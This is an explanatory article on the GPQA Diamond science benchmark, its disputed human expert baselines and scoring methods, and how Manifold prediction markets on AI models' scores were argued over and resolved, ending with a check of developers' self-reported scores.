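# Manifold markets on AI models' scores on the GPQA Diamond science test

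## The GPQA test, its expert scores and how a Manifold market works

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. David Rein and seven co-authors published it in November 2023 as a test for AI language models. "Google-proof" means that the answers are hard to find with a web search. AI companies soon adopted a 198-question subset, GPQA Diamond, as a standard measure of scientific ability. In 2024 and 2025, users of Manifold, a prediction site that runs on play money, bet on when a model would reach particular GPQA scores, including the score of human experts. The best models now answer about 95% of the Diamond questions correctly, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, called the test "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). In early 2024 experts still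 scored higher than the models, but there was more than one expert score to compare the models with.

### Writing and checking the questions

Rein's team paid people who held a PhD, or were working towards one, to write multiple-choice questions with four options in their own field. A second expert in the same field, called an expert validator, tried to answer each question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it. Another expert validator tried the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields attempted the question with unrestricted access to the web. These non-experts could earn bonuses for right answers and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

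If a second expert independently reaches the writer's answer, the question probably has one correct answer that does not depend on the writer's opinion. It probably also requires knowledge of the field if able outsiders get it wrong even with a search engine.

GPQA comes in three nested sets. The extended set holds 546 questions, essentially everything the team collected. A first round of filtering leaves the 448 questions of the main set, and a stricter one leaves the 198 of Diamond. A question qualifies for Diamond if it meets two conditions:

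- Both expert validators gave the writer's answer, or one did and the other made a mistake that they clearly recognised afterwards.
- No more than one of the three non-experts answered correctly, a condition that Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, also gives.

This rule makes Diamond harder than the full collection for outsiders and easier for experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent results page, describes it as the "most challenging" part of GPQA, which is true only for outsiders. Epoch AI (2024) described it as a "higher-quality, challenging subset", which is more accurate, since requiring experts to agree removes faulty questions. Some faults probably remain, because the check does not catch an expert who chooses the writer's answer for a bad reason.

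### The published human scores

Four figures for human performance circulate, and they do not all describe the same questions.

| Score | Who achieved it | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Expert validators | Extended |
| 74% | Expert validators, after discounting mistakes they recognised | Extended |
| 34% | Skilled non-experts with web access | Extended |
| 81.3% | Expert validators | Diamond |

Expert validators gave the question writer's answer 65% of the time. The other 35% includes both flawed questions and sound questions that the validators got wrong. To separate the two, Rein's team read what the validators had written after learning the intended answer. In a quarter of the disagreements, the validator described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as correct adds just under 9 points, which brings the figure to 74%. This is closer to an estimate of how many questions are sound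 than to a score that any expert achieved in the test, because it credits validators for mistakes they recognized only after seeing the answers.

The expert score is 81.3% rather than 100% because the Diamond rule makes an exception for recognised mistakes. Two expert validators for each of the 198 questions gave 396 answers, and 81.3% of those is 322. That total is consistent with both experts answering 124 questions correctly and only one expert answering the other 74 correctly. A fresh group of experts would probably score lower, since the team chose these questions partly because the original validators had answered them correctly.

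Descriptions of the test often present figures from a larger question set as if they were results on Diamond. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) introduces the 198 Diamond questions and then gives 65%, 74% and 34% as the human results, without indicating that they come from a larger set. Artificial Analysis likewise puts the 65% and the 34% next to the 198 questions. The 34% cannot be right for Diamond, because if no more than one in three non-experts answered each question correctly, their average cannot exceed 33.3%. LabIndex, a catalogue of AI tests, separately lists 81.3% as the experts' accuracy on Diamond, and Manifold traders who had consulted the GPQA paper gave the same figure. A page on the UK government's *GPQA* evaluation gives 69.7% and credits it to the paper, although it comes from experts whom OpenAI recruited in 2024.

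These slips matter to anyone betting on whether a model has "passed the experts". A model that scores 70% on Diamond beats the experts if their score is taken to be 65%, but falls well short if it is taken to be 81.3%.

Guessing among four options gives 25%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 39%, according to the description of Gabriel Wu's Manifold market *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?* So when GPQA was published, a leading model scored 14 points above chance and only 5 above outsiders with a search engine.

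### How to score a model

A language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so its score depends on how the tester counts the answers. The single-answer score, which developers label pass@1, is accuracy when each answer is marked on its own. The majority-vote score is accuracy when the model answers each question many times and the tester marks only its most common answer. In the label cons@64, "cons" stands for "consensus" and 64 is the number of answers in the vote.

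Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each:

| Question | Right answers | Commonest wrong answer | Single-answer score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 80% | Right |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 40% | Right |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 30% | Wrong |

The model's single-answer score is the average of 80, 40 and 30, or 50%, while its majority-vote score is two out of three, or 67%. On the second question, the model is wrong more often than right, but its wrong answers are spread over several options, so the right one still wins the vote. Meincke and colleagues point out that with four options, 26 right answers out of 100 can be enough to win.

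Voting usually raises a model's score, but not always. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o scores 50.6% on Diamond with single answers and 56.1% with a vote among 64. With voting, the newer o1's score on the biology questions falls from 69.2% to 68.4%. This happens because, when a model favours a wrong answer to a question, the vote discards its occasional right ones, as on the third question in the example.

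Testers can also score answers much more strictly. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o every Diamond question 100 times. When they required a right answer on at least 51 of the 100 attempts, the model scored about 22 points above guessing. When they required a right answer on all 100, the margin shrank to 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Small changes in wording, such as "please" in place of "I order you", shifted the results on some individual questions by tens of points, but these shifts mostly averaged out over the whole set.

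Different testers can therefore report very different scores for the same model. The UK government's evaluation put GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on Diamond, while Vals AI recorded 86.6%, probably because they used different settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. Formatting can also affect scores. Epoch AI gives no credit for a reply that does not state its answer in the required form, so a model that ignores this instruction can score lower than it would by guessing.

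The test is also small, with 198 questions worth about half a percentage point each. The 65.2% score in the UK government's evaluation has a standard error of 3.4 points, which reflects chance in which questions were included. A lead of two or three points over an expert score is therefore weak evidence of greater ability, though it may be enough to settle a bet.

### How a Manifold market works

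Any user can write a question on Manifold, whereas on most betting sites the company writes them. The creator of a market writes a question, usually one with a yes or no answer, describes what will count as a yes, and sets a closing date. Creating the market costs some mana (Ṁ), the site's play money, and the fee goes into a pool that others can trade against. New users get Ṁ1,000 for free and can buy more, but they cannot turn mana back into cash.

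Traders then spend mana on YES or NO shares. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO. Someone who thinks the chance of YES is 75% should be willing to pay up to Ṁ0.75 for one, so the price can be read as a probability. If the price is Ṁ0.60, that trader expects to gain by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up. Traders can also sell before the market closes, or place an order to buy at a price they choose.

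An automatic formula sets the price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe its basic version. The pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, and the price of YES is

*n* / (*n* + *y*).

When a trader spends an amount *x* on YES, the market adds *x* shares of each kind to the pool, then pays out enough YES shares to bring the product *y* × *n* back to its earlier value. If a pool holds 100 shares of each kind, the price is 50%. When a trader spends Ṁ10 on YES, the pool grows to 110 of each. It must keep 90.9 YES shares to bring the product back to 10,000, so the trader receives the other 19.1. The new price is 110 / 200.9, or about 55%. In a pool ten times as large, Ṁ10 would move the price only to 50.5%.

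When the outcome is known, the creator resolves the market, and the holders of winning shares collect their mana. Creators may use their own judgement and can choose YES, NO or a percentage in between, though Manifold recommends a full YES or NO unless there is good reason for a split. Moderators can overturn a decision in exceptional circumstances, and they can cancel a market and return everyone's stake. In a post about its origins, Manifold conceded that there were "so many ways for this mechanism to go wrong", because a creator can be dishonest or traders may disagree with an honest decision.

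### Why a thinly traded price is weak evidence

Manifold's prices have a good record overall. Rasooly and Rozzi cite data from November 2023 in which markets priced near 40% resolved YES about 40% of the time. But this is an average over many markets and doesn't show that any particular price is accurate. In a small market, the price may reflect the last trader's opinion, and the profit from correcting it may be too small to attract other traders.

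Rasooly and Rozzi tested how quickly traders correct a price change that reflects no new information. In each of 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose to buy enough YES shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points, buy enough NO shares to lower it by 5, or do nothing. They included only markets where such a move would cost at most 200 mana (Ṁ200), which sold for $2 at the time. The purchases opened a gap of 10 points between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days, by which time other traders had undone only 44% of the change.

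In markets with fewer traders than the median, prices recovered 17% of the way in a week, compared with 33% in the rest. This comparison is less certain than the main result because Rasooly and Rozzi could not randomly assign the number of traders, and the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also left out markets with fewer than ten traders, where the problem is probably worst. They suspect that the effects of their bets lasted partly because the bets were small enough to look plausible, so a cruder attempt to shift a price might not last as long.

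Wu's market on human experts had 56 traders in a copy of its page from 30 November 2024. That is busy by the standards of the experiment, where the quarter of markets with the most traders also averaged 56. Even in that quarter, close to two thirds of the artificial shift remained a week later. A GPQA market can therefore move a few points without anyone having learned anything about AI.

The price reflects traders' predictions of the creator's decision as well as of the model's score, because that decision determines how they are paid. Someone certain that a model would reach 78% on Diamond by the deadline could still hesitate to buy YES in a market on "beating human experts", because 78% is above two of the published expert scores and below the third.

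## The market on beating human experts by January 2025

This problem arose in Gabriel Wu's market on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced that its new model o1 had scored about 78% on Diamond. Traders disagreed over whether that settled the bet, and they still disagreed on 30 November, a month before the deadline, when the price was 85% and traders had exchanged about Ṁ39,000.

### The terms of the bet

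Wu's four-line description linked to the GPQA paper, defined "human expert" as a score of 74%, gave GPT-4's score for comparison, and allowed the model to use external tools such as Google and Wolfram Alpha, a website that does calculations. It did not specify which of the three question sets would count.

In the comments, traders asked Wu to clarify what the rules had left open. Wu chose the extended set because the 74% figure came from it, and promised to rely on outside testers if a model's developer published no score on that set. Wu also allowed any "scaffolding or ensembling" because the original rules had set no limit. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it, for instance, run searches or check its own drafts. Ensembling combines several answers, for example by majority vote.

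A model could therefore use every aid, but 74% on the extended set is very hard to reach. The experts reached it only with credit for mistakes they recognised later, which a model does not get. Suppose exactly 74% of the extended questions are sound, and on the flawed ones a model matches the writer's answer only by chance, one time in four. A model that answered every sound question correctly would then score about 80%, and a model would need to get 91% of the sound questions right to score 74%. One trader made the same point by calling 74% "the objectivity limit of the test set itself".

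### OpenAI's result for o1

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Its scores rose with the time it had to reason, and OpenAI tested it at the maximum setting. It scored 77.3% on Diamond with single answers and 78.0% with a majority vote among 64 answers. OpenAI did not release o1 that day but released an early version called o1-preview.

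The single-answer scores varied widely by subject:

| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All of Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 40.2% | 61.6% | 50.6% |
| o1-preview | 89.4% | 59.9% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 92.8% | 64.7% | 69.2% | 77.3% |

Compared with GPT-4o, o1 gained 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. OpenAI's table has no expert scores by subject, so it is unclear whether o1 outscored chemists in chemistry or scored below them and made up the difference in physics.

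OpenAI's majority-vote scores appear to contain an error. The subject scores fit a split of 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. With that split, o1's majority vote was correct on 81 physics, 61 chemistry and 13 biology questions, or 155 of 198 (78.3%). The same calculation gives o1-preview 147, or 74.2%. But OpenAI lists overall scores of 78.0% for o1 and 78.3% for o1-preview. Traders who credited o1 with 78.3% had taken the number from the o1-preview column, but it may well be o1's true score. The discrepancy is trivial for o1, but it determines whether o1-preview barely reached 74% or exceeded it by 4 points.

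OpenAI "recruited experts with PhDs" to answer Diamond questions, and o1 scored higher than they did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of experts, how long they had, or whether they could search the web. Traders quoted the experts' score as 69.7%, and a press article reprinted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives it as "just under 70%". A score of 69.7% equals 138 right answers out of 198, which would fit one expert answer per question.

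Vals AI later recorded 73.2% for o1, below Wu's 74%. According to its results page, *o1*, the company tested the version released on 17 December 2024 with reasoning effort set to "high". OpenAI may have tested a different version, or used a different amount of reasoning, in September. The prompts may have differed too, since Vals AI asked the questions both with and without five worked examples.

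The table below shows how far each o1 score stood above or below the three expert scores in dispute, in percentage points.

| Expert score | Single answers (77.3%) | Majority vote (78.0%) | Vals AI (73.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.7%, OpenAI's experts on Diamond | +7.6 | +8.3 | +3.5 |
| 74%, Wu's bar, from the extended set | +3.3 | +4.0 | −0.8 |
| 81.3%, original validators on Diamond | −4.0 | −3.3 | −8.1 |

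With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a sampling error of about 3 points. In OpenAI's own test, o1 led the recruited experts by about two and a half times that, so the lead was probably real, but it is less certain because the experts' 69.7% has a similar error. o1's distances from 74% and 81.3% are close to the size of the error, so a different sample of equally hard questions could easily have put it below 74% or above 81.3%.

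### The dispute among traders

Early on, a trader mistakenly wrote that o1 had scored 93% on Diamond "with maximum scaffolding", which would have exceeded every expert score. The 93% came from AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, on which OpenAI had generated 1,000 answers to each problem and used a scoring program to pick among them. Another trader pointed out that the Diamond score was 77.3%, and the first conceded the error.

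Traders disagreed more seriously about what a Diamond score implied for the extended set. One, who had just bought Ṁ750 of NO, pointed out that o1's result was on Diamond and said its questions were probably easier. Another replied with an answer from Perplexity, an AI search service, that described Diamond as the harder set. Others checked the GPQA paper and found that experts score higher on Diamond than on the extended set, while non-experts score lower.

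The experts scored 16 points lower on the extended set than on Diamond, and the same drop would take o1 from 77% to 61%. According to one trader, GPT-4 had scored about the same on both sets, and if o1 did too, it would stay near 77%. Neither result is enough to predict how a model like o1 would score on the extended set, and Wu's bar of 74% lies between the two estimates.

Wu nevertheless planned at first to extrapolate from the Diamond scores if nobody ran o1 on the extended set, and expected to resolve the market YES on that basis. To stay objective, Wu had sold all of their own shares and promised not to bet again. A trader objected that nobody knew how the two sets compared at such high scores. The objection was sound, because the two estimates are far apart.

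Another trader was about 95% confident that o1 with web search would beat the experts on the extended set, but thought there was less than a 25% chance that anyone would check. Under Wu's original terms, the bet therefore depended partly on whether someone would run the test.

One trader then argued for dropping the extended set, saying they had found no outside tester who had ever used it and that GPQA's creators did not recommend it. The trader added that a fair comparison with 74% would require giving the model the same second look at its mistakes that the experts had received, and that the market's description had never named the extended set, which appeared only in the comments. Wu replied, "I'm convinced", agreed to use Diamond, and asked whether o1 already made the answer YES.

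The change of question set left it unclear what score a model needed, because the 74% still in the description came from the extended set. Traders on the YES side argued for 69.7%, the score of the experts OpenAI had tested, because those experts had played no part in choosing the questions. They dismissed the alternative, 81.3%, as a statistical artefact. A trader on the NO side answered that the market was not about beating "a hired set of experts", and that the equivalent on Diamond of the stated 74% was 81.3%.

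The NO side also pointed out that the market's price had been only about 50% with five months to go, even though Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had already scored 67.2% on Diamond with a majority vote among 32 answers. They argued that traders would hardly have been so doubtful if a model needed just 69.7%. The reply was that nobody knew the 69.7% figure before September. That is true, but it does not fully answer the point that people had bet on the understanding that the threshold was high. The old price does not show that traders expected a threshold of 81.3% either, since a trader who expected Wu to require 74% on Diamond could also have thought the chance was about even.

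### How selection inflates the validators' score

The argument against 81.3% is that the way the Diamond questions were chosen inflated it, a selection effect. In an example with invented numbers, two validators answer every question, and each is independently right 70% of the time. Both are then right on 49% of the questions, exactly one on 42%, and neither on 9%.

If the team discards only the questions that both validators missed, 91% of the questions remain. The validators keep all their right answers, so their average score rises to 70/91, or 77%. If the team keeps only the questions that both validators got right, the validators score 100%. A new expert of the same ability would still score 70% on either set, because the selection picks out the validators' lucky guesses along with their knowledge.

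That version assumes all questions are equally hard. In practice, questions that two experts answer correctly tend to be easier or better written, so a new expert should do somewhat better on them. Suppose instead that an expert has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, which still averages 70%.

| Questions kept in the toy case | Validators | New expert, equal difficulty | New expert, mixed difficulty |
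|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| At least one validator right | 77% (80% if mixed) | 70% | 73% |
| Both validators right | 100% | 70% | 81% |

The Diamond rule, with its exception for recognised mistakes, falls between the two filters, so 81.3% overestimates what similar experts would score on a first attempt. The toy case cannot show by how much, because that depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty.

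A trader on the YES side called 81.3% an "upper bound" on expert performance. That is reasonable for similar experts working under the same conditions, but more specialised experts, or experts with more time, could exceed it.

### How good a baseline 69.7% was

Testing new people avoids the selection effect, so OpenAI's 69.7% is the right kind of measurement for a claim about beating experts. But OpenAI gave so few details that it is hard to judge how good the measurement was. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how many people were in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Of these, OpenAI's announcement gives only the qualifications.

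The missing details matter because 69.7% would understate what experts can do if the recruits worked quickly or answered questions outside their specialism. Part of the 11.6-point gap between 69.7% and 81.3% may come from effort or working conditions, and the rest from selection. The trader who called OpenAI's experts "more qualified" because all of them had PhDs, unlike some of the original validators, had no information on how quickly they worked or whether the questions matched their specialism.

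The standard appeared almost a year after o1, and OpenAI's announcement was not the only incomplete report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared spring 2025 reports from three leading developers with the same standard and found "noticeable differences" from its criteria.

Later work also supports the distinction between checking a test and taking it. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests how well models judge machine-learning research, had 83 validators from an annotation company and nine expert contractors check a sample of its items. The paper warns against interpreting the rates at which they chose the original research as human performance on the test. One person reviewed each item, and the sample deliberately overrepresented difficult ones. That would tend to lower the validators' rate, whereas GPQA's selection of questions raised its experts'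 score.

A more careful baseline is expensive. For *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose research experiments, the researchers recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two people attempted each task, with equal limits on time and computing power and the same AI coding assistant. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

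*TasteVal* then uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert score, which is a higher bar than the average expert. Each of the two toy validators above is right 70% of the time, but scored this way they would get 91% on the full set, because a question counts as correct if either of them gets it right.

Epoch AI ran into the same issue with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes how about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams and had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions with internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but fell short of the teams' combined score, which counts a question as solved if any team solved it. On Diamond, the equivalent score for the two validators is 100%, because the selection rule requires at least one of them to have answered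 each question correctly, so no model could beat it. "Human experts" in Wu's title more naturally means typical experts than the best answer from any of them, which favours using an average score from people who had no part in the selection.

OpenAI has continued to use roughly its own figure. Its *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) gives GPQA's expert baseline as 70%. The accompanying paper, *FrontierScience*, credits that number to Rein's team, but the number matches none of the team's published scores and most likely comes from the experts OpenAI recruited itself.

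### How the market should have resolved

Wu's decision to use Diamond was practical, but it came after o1's score was public, and it helped the YES side. Anyone who had bought NO after Wu named the extended set had a fair complaint. One trader argued that the rule still applied even if it was inconvenient, so someone should run the extended set, and if nobody would, Wu should cancel the market and return the stakes. YES traders replied that a creator's comments aren't binding unless the creator changes the description. That defence is weak because the comment was Wu's own answer about the terms.

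Once Diamond was the agreed set, the wording favoured YES. The description still gave 74% as the expert score, and o1 had scored higher than that in OpenAI's test, with or without voting. It had also outscored the only new group of experts to have taken the test.

The price of 85% in late November suggests that traders were not sure Wu would see it that way. A YES share bought at Ṁ0.85 would return Ṁ1, a gain of almost 18% in little more than a month, which is a lot for traders to pass up if they were certain of the outcome. Some of the discount may only reflect how slowly prices correct on Manifold. The rest probably reflected the risk that Wu would settle on 81.3% and no model would reach it in time.

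That risk disappeared in December, when OpenAI reported 87.7% for o3, its next major model. The same figure settled romeodean's (2024) question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* The trader who had argued hardest for the higher bar had already accepted that a Diamond score above 81.3% by the end of the year would justify YES. After OpenAI's report, only someone who insisted on an actual test with the extended set had grounds to object.

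Wu's final decision is unknown. A copy of the Manifold page from September 2025, more than eight months after the deadline, has neither a price nor an outcome.

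## The markets on OpenAI's next major model and on the best score of 2024

Wu's market did not specify which questions or which expert score would decide it. Matthew Barnett, another Manifold user, set fixed thresholds instead, but had to define which model would count. Barnett asked in one market whether OpenAI's next major model after GPT-4 would score above 70% on GPQA, and in another whether it would score above 74%. The choice of model mattered for the 74% threshold, because o1 and GPT-5 both scored above it, while GPT-4.5, released between them, scored 71.4%.

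### Which model counted

Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* and Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy* have the same rules apart from the threshold. The "next major release" is the next OpenAI model that meets at least one of three tests:

- OpenAI's staff consistently call it "GPT-4.5" or "GPT-5".
- A credible source estimates that its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations (FLOP), about five times what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.
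- More than 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers consider it GPT-4's successor, if Barnett polls them.

The model could use any method, but the score had to appear in OpenAI's first credible publication of its results. A trader asked whether this meant the model as it stood at release, and the answer was yes.

Barnett described GPQA as a set of 448 questions, which is the main set, although OpenAI normally reports scores on Diamond. Barnett also attributed the experts' scores of 65% and 74% to those 448 questions. This error comes from the GPQA paper's abstract, which gives the size of the main set next to scores from the extended set. None of the traders who commented asked for the main set to be strictly required, which would have left the markets with no OpenAI score to settle on.

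Traders disagreed about o1. One declared the 70% market settled as soon as OpenAI published o1's score. Another replied that o1 was not a major release as Barnett had defined it, and the evidence supports that. Its name doesn't fit the definition, and it probably fell short on computing power too. In a breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put GPT-4o's training at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that turning it into a reasoning model like o1 took another 1% to 30%, for a total of at most 6.5 × 10²⁵. The only other way for o1 to qualify was the Twitter poll, and there is no mention in the traders' comments of Barnett holding one.

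The trader who ruled out o1 thought GPT-4o might qualify through such a poll, though not in the spirit of the rules. If GPT-4o had qualified, both markets would have resolved NO.

| Model | Announced | OpenAI's GPQA score | How it could qualify | Above 70%? | Above 74%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53.6% | Poll only | No | No |
| o1 | September 2024 | 78.0% | Poll, or an unexpectedly high compute estimate | Yes | Yes |
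| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 71.4% | Name | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.7% | Name, if GPT-4.5 is passed over | Yes | Yes |

### How the 74% market should have resolved

GPT-4.5's name meets the first test, and OpenAI's 27 February announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), gives its score as 71.4%. On a literal reading of the rules, the answer is therefore YES for the 70% threshold and NO for the 74% threshold.

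GPT-4.5 may also have met the second test. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but it inferred this from the model's test scores, and that method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI has better evidence about the hardware. Its spending analysis gives a range of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training. If OpenAI got 40% of that, the smallest cluster running for the shortest time would have done about 1.2 × 10²⁶. Computing power also gives no reason to skip GPT-4.5 and wait for GPT-5, since Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more.

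Barnett's definition of a "major release" mentions GPT-4.5 by name. The best argument for passing over the model anyway is that OpenAI released it as a "research preview" and said it was not a replacement for GPT-4o.

A YES trader could also have cited the words "any method". GPT-4.5 scored 2.6 points below 74%, a gap of about five Diamond questions, and a majority vote had raised GPT-4o's score by more than twice that much. But the rules required a published score, and OpenAI's announcement gave no higher one for GPT-4.5.

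The market nevertheless resolved YES on 28 August 2025, three weeks after GPT-5 came out. A trader had written that it should resolve YES "given GPT-5's performance". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 85.7% on Diamond for GPT-5 without tools, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer. No trader mentioned GPT-4.5 in the comments.

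Traders seem to have been waiting for GPT-5 all along. The market's price was 85% on 12 April 2025, six weeks after OpenAI had published a score that should have resolved it NO. Barnett had also used the same three tests in *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*, a market about SWE-bench, a benchmark of whether models can fix real software faults. GPT-4.5 scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of that benchmark, but the market was still open in July 2025 at a price of 65%.

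If everyone understood the market to be about GPT-5, the resolution matched what they thought they were betting on. It was still hard on anyone who had read the rules closely and bought NO.

The outcome of the 70% market is unknown, but it hardly depends on this dispute. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both scored above 70%, and the answer would have been NO only if GPT-4o counted as the next major model.

### Prices that contradicted each other

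Any model that scores above 74% also scores above 70%, so the probability in the 70% market should always have been at least as high as in the 74% market, but in April 2025 it was lower. The 70% market stood at 66% on 5 April and, in a list of related questions on Manifold, at 75% on 17 April. The Manifold page for the 74% market showed 86% on 18 April.

At those prices, a trader could have bought one YES share at the lower threshold for about Ṁ0.75 and one NO share at the higher threshold for about Ṁ0.14, a total of Ṁ0.89.

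| Score of the model that counts | YES at 70% pays | NO at 74% pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or below | Ṁ0 | Ṁ1 | Ṁ1 |
| Above 70%, up to 74% | Ṁ1 | Ṁ1 | Ṁ2 |
| Above 74% | Ṁ1 | Ṁ0 | Ṁ1 |

The pair makes a profit whatever the score, as long as Barnett judges both markets by the same model. The pair would have more than doubled the trader's money if that model had been GPT-4.5.

Traders probably didn't take this profit because it was tiny. Only ten people had traded in the 70% market by 5 April, and they had exchanged Ṁ217 in total. In a pool that small, buying would have quickly reduced the profit, and the buyer might have had to wait months to collect what was left. The 74% market had only 16 traders, and the most successful one eventually made Ṁ61.

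The difference between the two prices should equal the probability of a score above 70% and no higher than 74%, a range in which GPT-4.5 had already scored. The difference was minus 11 percentage points. A probability can't be negative, so at least one of the prices was wrong, whatever traders believed about OpenAI.

### The best score of 2024

In Jonas Vollmer's Manifold market, traders predicted the highest Diamond score that any AI system would reach before 2025, rather than whether a particular model would reach a set threshold. It was part of a series by a group of Harvard students working on AI safety. The rules allowed any improvement made after training but no human help, and any credible public result counted, including a company's blog post. In mid-March 2024 the record was 59.5%, which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had reached with a majority vote among 32 answers.

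When o1 came out, a trader suggested that the answer might already be 93%, but that was the mathematics score, which had also misled a trader in Wu's market.

The record then stayed near 78% until 20 December, when OpenAI presented o3. *Live blog* (2024) by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart with o1 at 78.0% and o3 at 87.7%. That put o3 above all the published expert scores, including the original validators' 81.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils o3, its most advanced reasoning model yet* compared o3's score only with the lowest of the disputed figures, the "roughly 70 percent" that OpenAI gave for PhD experts.

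The version of o3 that scored 87.7% was not yet on sale, and OpenAI never released it. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a post by ARC Prize, which had tested o3 on visual puzzles in December, reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. OpenAI later listed the released model at 83.3% on Diamond, two points above the validators. Vollmer's rules did not require a released model, so the 87.7% counted. A question restricted to models on sale would probably have settled nearer to o1's 78%.

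The matching question on Metaculus, by romeodean, opened on 24 March 2024 and closed on 31 December with 31 forecasters. Their closing forecast was 87.6%, 0.1 percentage points below the result. OpenAI had published the result eleven days before the question closed, so forecasters could copy it.

A fair test of foresight would use a forecast made before December, and preferably before o1. For one of its scores, Metaculus had chosen such a date, 27 March 2024, which was three days after the question opened. The forecast on that day is unknown, so the near-perfect closing figure is not evidence that anyone foresaw a rise of 28 points in nine months.

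### What a number reveals and a threshold hides

A yes-or-no market hides how badly traders underestimated progress if the result lands far above the threshold. For example, a forecaster who predicted in March 2024 that the best score of the year would be 75% would have been almost 13 points too low on the numerical question. If asked only whether the record would pass 74%, the same forecaster would have correctly answered yes.

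The price of a threshold market is also hard to translate into an expected score. A price of 85% for the 74% threshold could mean that traders are fairly sure of a score just above 74%, or that they expect 90% but see some risk of failure. Prices at several thresholds can distinguish these cases if they are consistent, but Barnett's were not.

A numerical market gives the expected score more directly. If the creator resolves it to a percentage, a YES share pays Ṁ0.877 for a score of 87.7%, so the price is roughly the average score that traders expect. The price does not show how unsure they are, but Metaculus asks each forecaster to assign probabilities across a range of possible values, so it can show the spread as well as the middle.

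Numerical questions have their own weakness, because a difference of even one point can change the answer. The two versions of o3 are 4.4 points apart, which would make no difference to a market with a threshold of 74% but changes the answer to Vollmer's. A question about the best score also selects the highest of many claims, which is more likely than most to have benefited from luck or favourable settings. Luck could easily decide a record between two models a point apart, though it does not plausibly explain o3's lead of almost ten points over o1.

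### Whether developers' own scores can be trusted

All of these markets settled, or could have settled, on a score that a company published for its own model. Epoch AI checked such scores against its own tests. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and looked up the Diamond score in the developer's release documents. Mistral had published none, so Epoch AI used an outside tester's result that Mistral had endorsed.

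It then divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5, the gap was 1.2 points and the standard error was 2.2, which gives 0.55. A result above about 2 or below about -2 would have counted as a significant difference, and none of the eight results was close to either threshold.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
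| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |

Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. Its check makes large inflation unlikely for these models, but it could not have detected the small differences that decide bets. The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points to be noticed. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. That slightly favours the developers, but eight models are too few to establish a pattern.

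The test was also more lenient than necessary. Most of the standard error comes from the choice of questions, which affects both scores equally because the developer and Epoch AI used the same ones. Comparing answers question by question would reveal smaller discrepancies, but would require the developers' individual answers as well as their totals.

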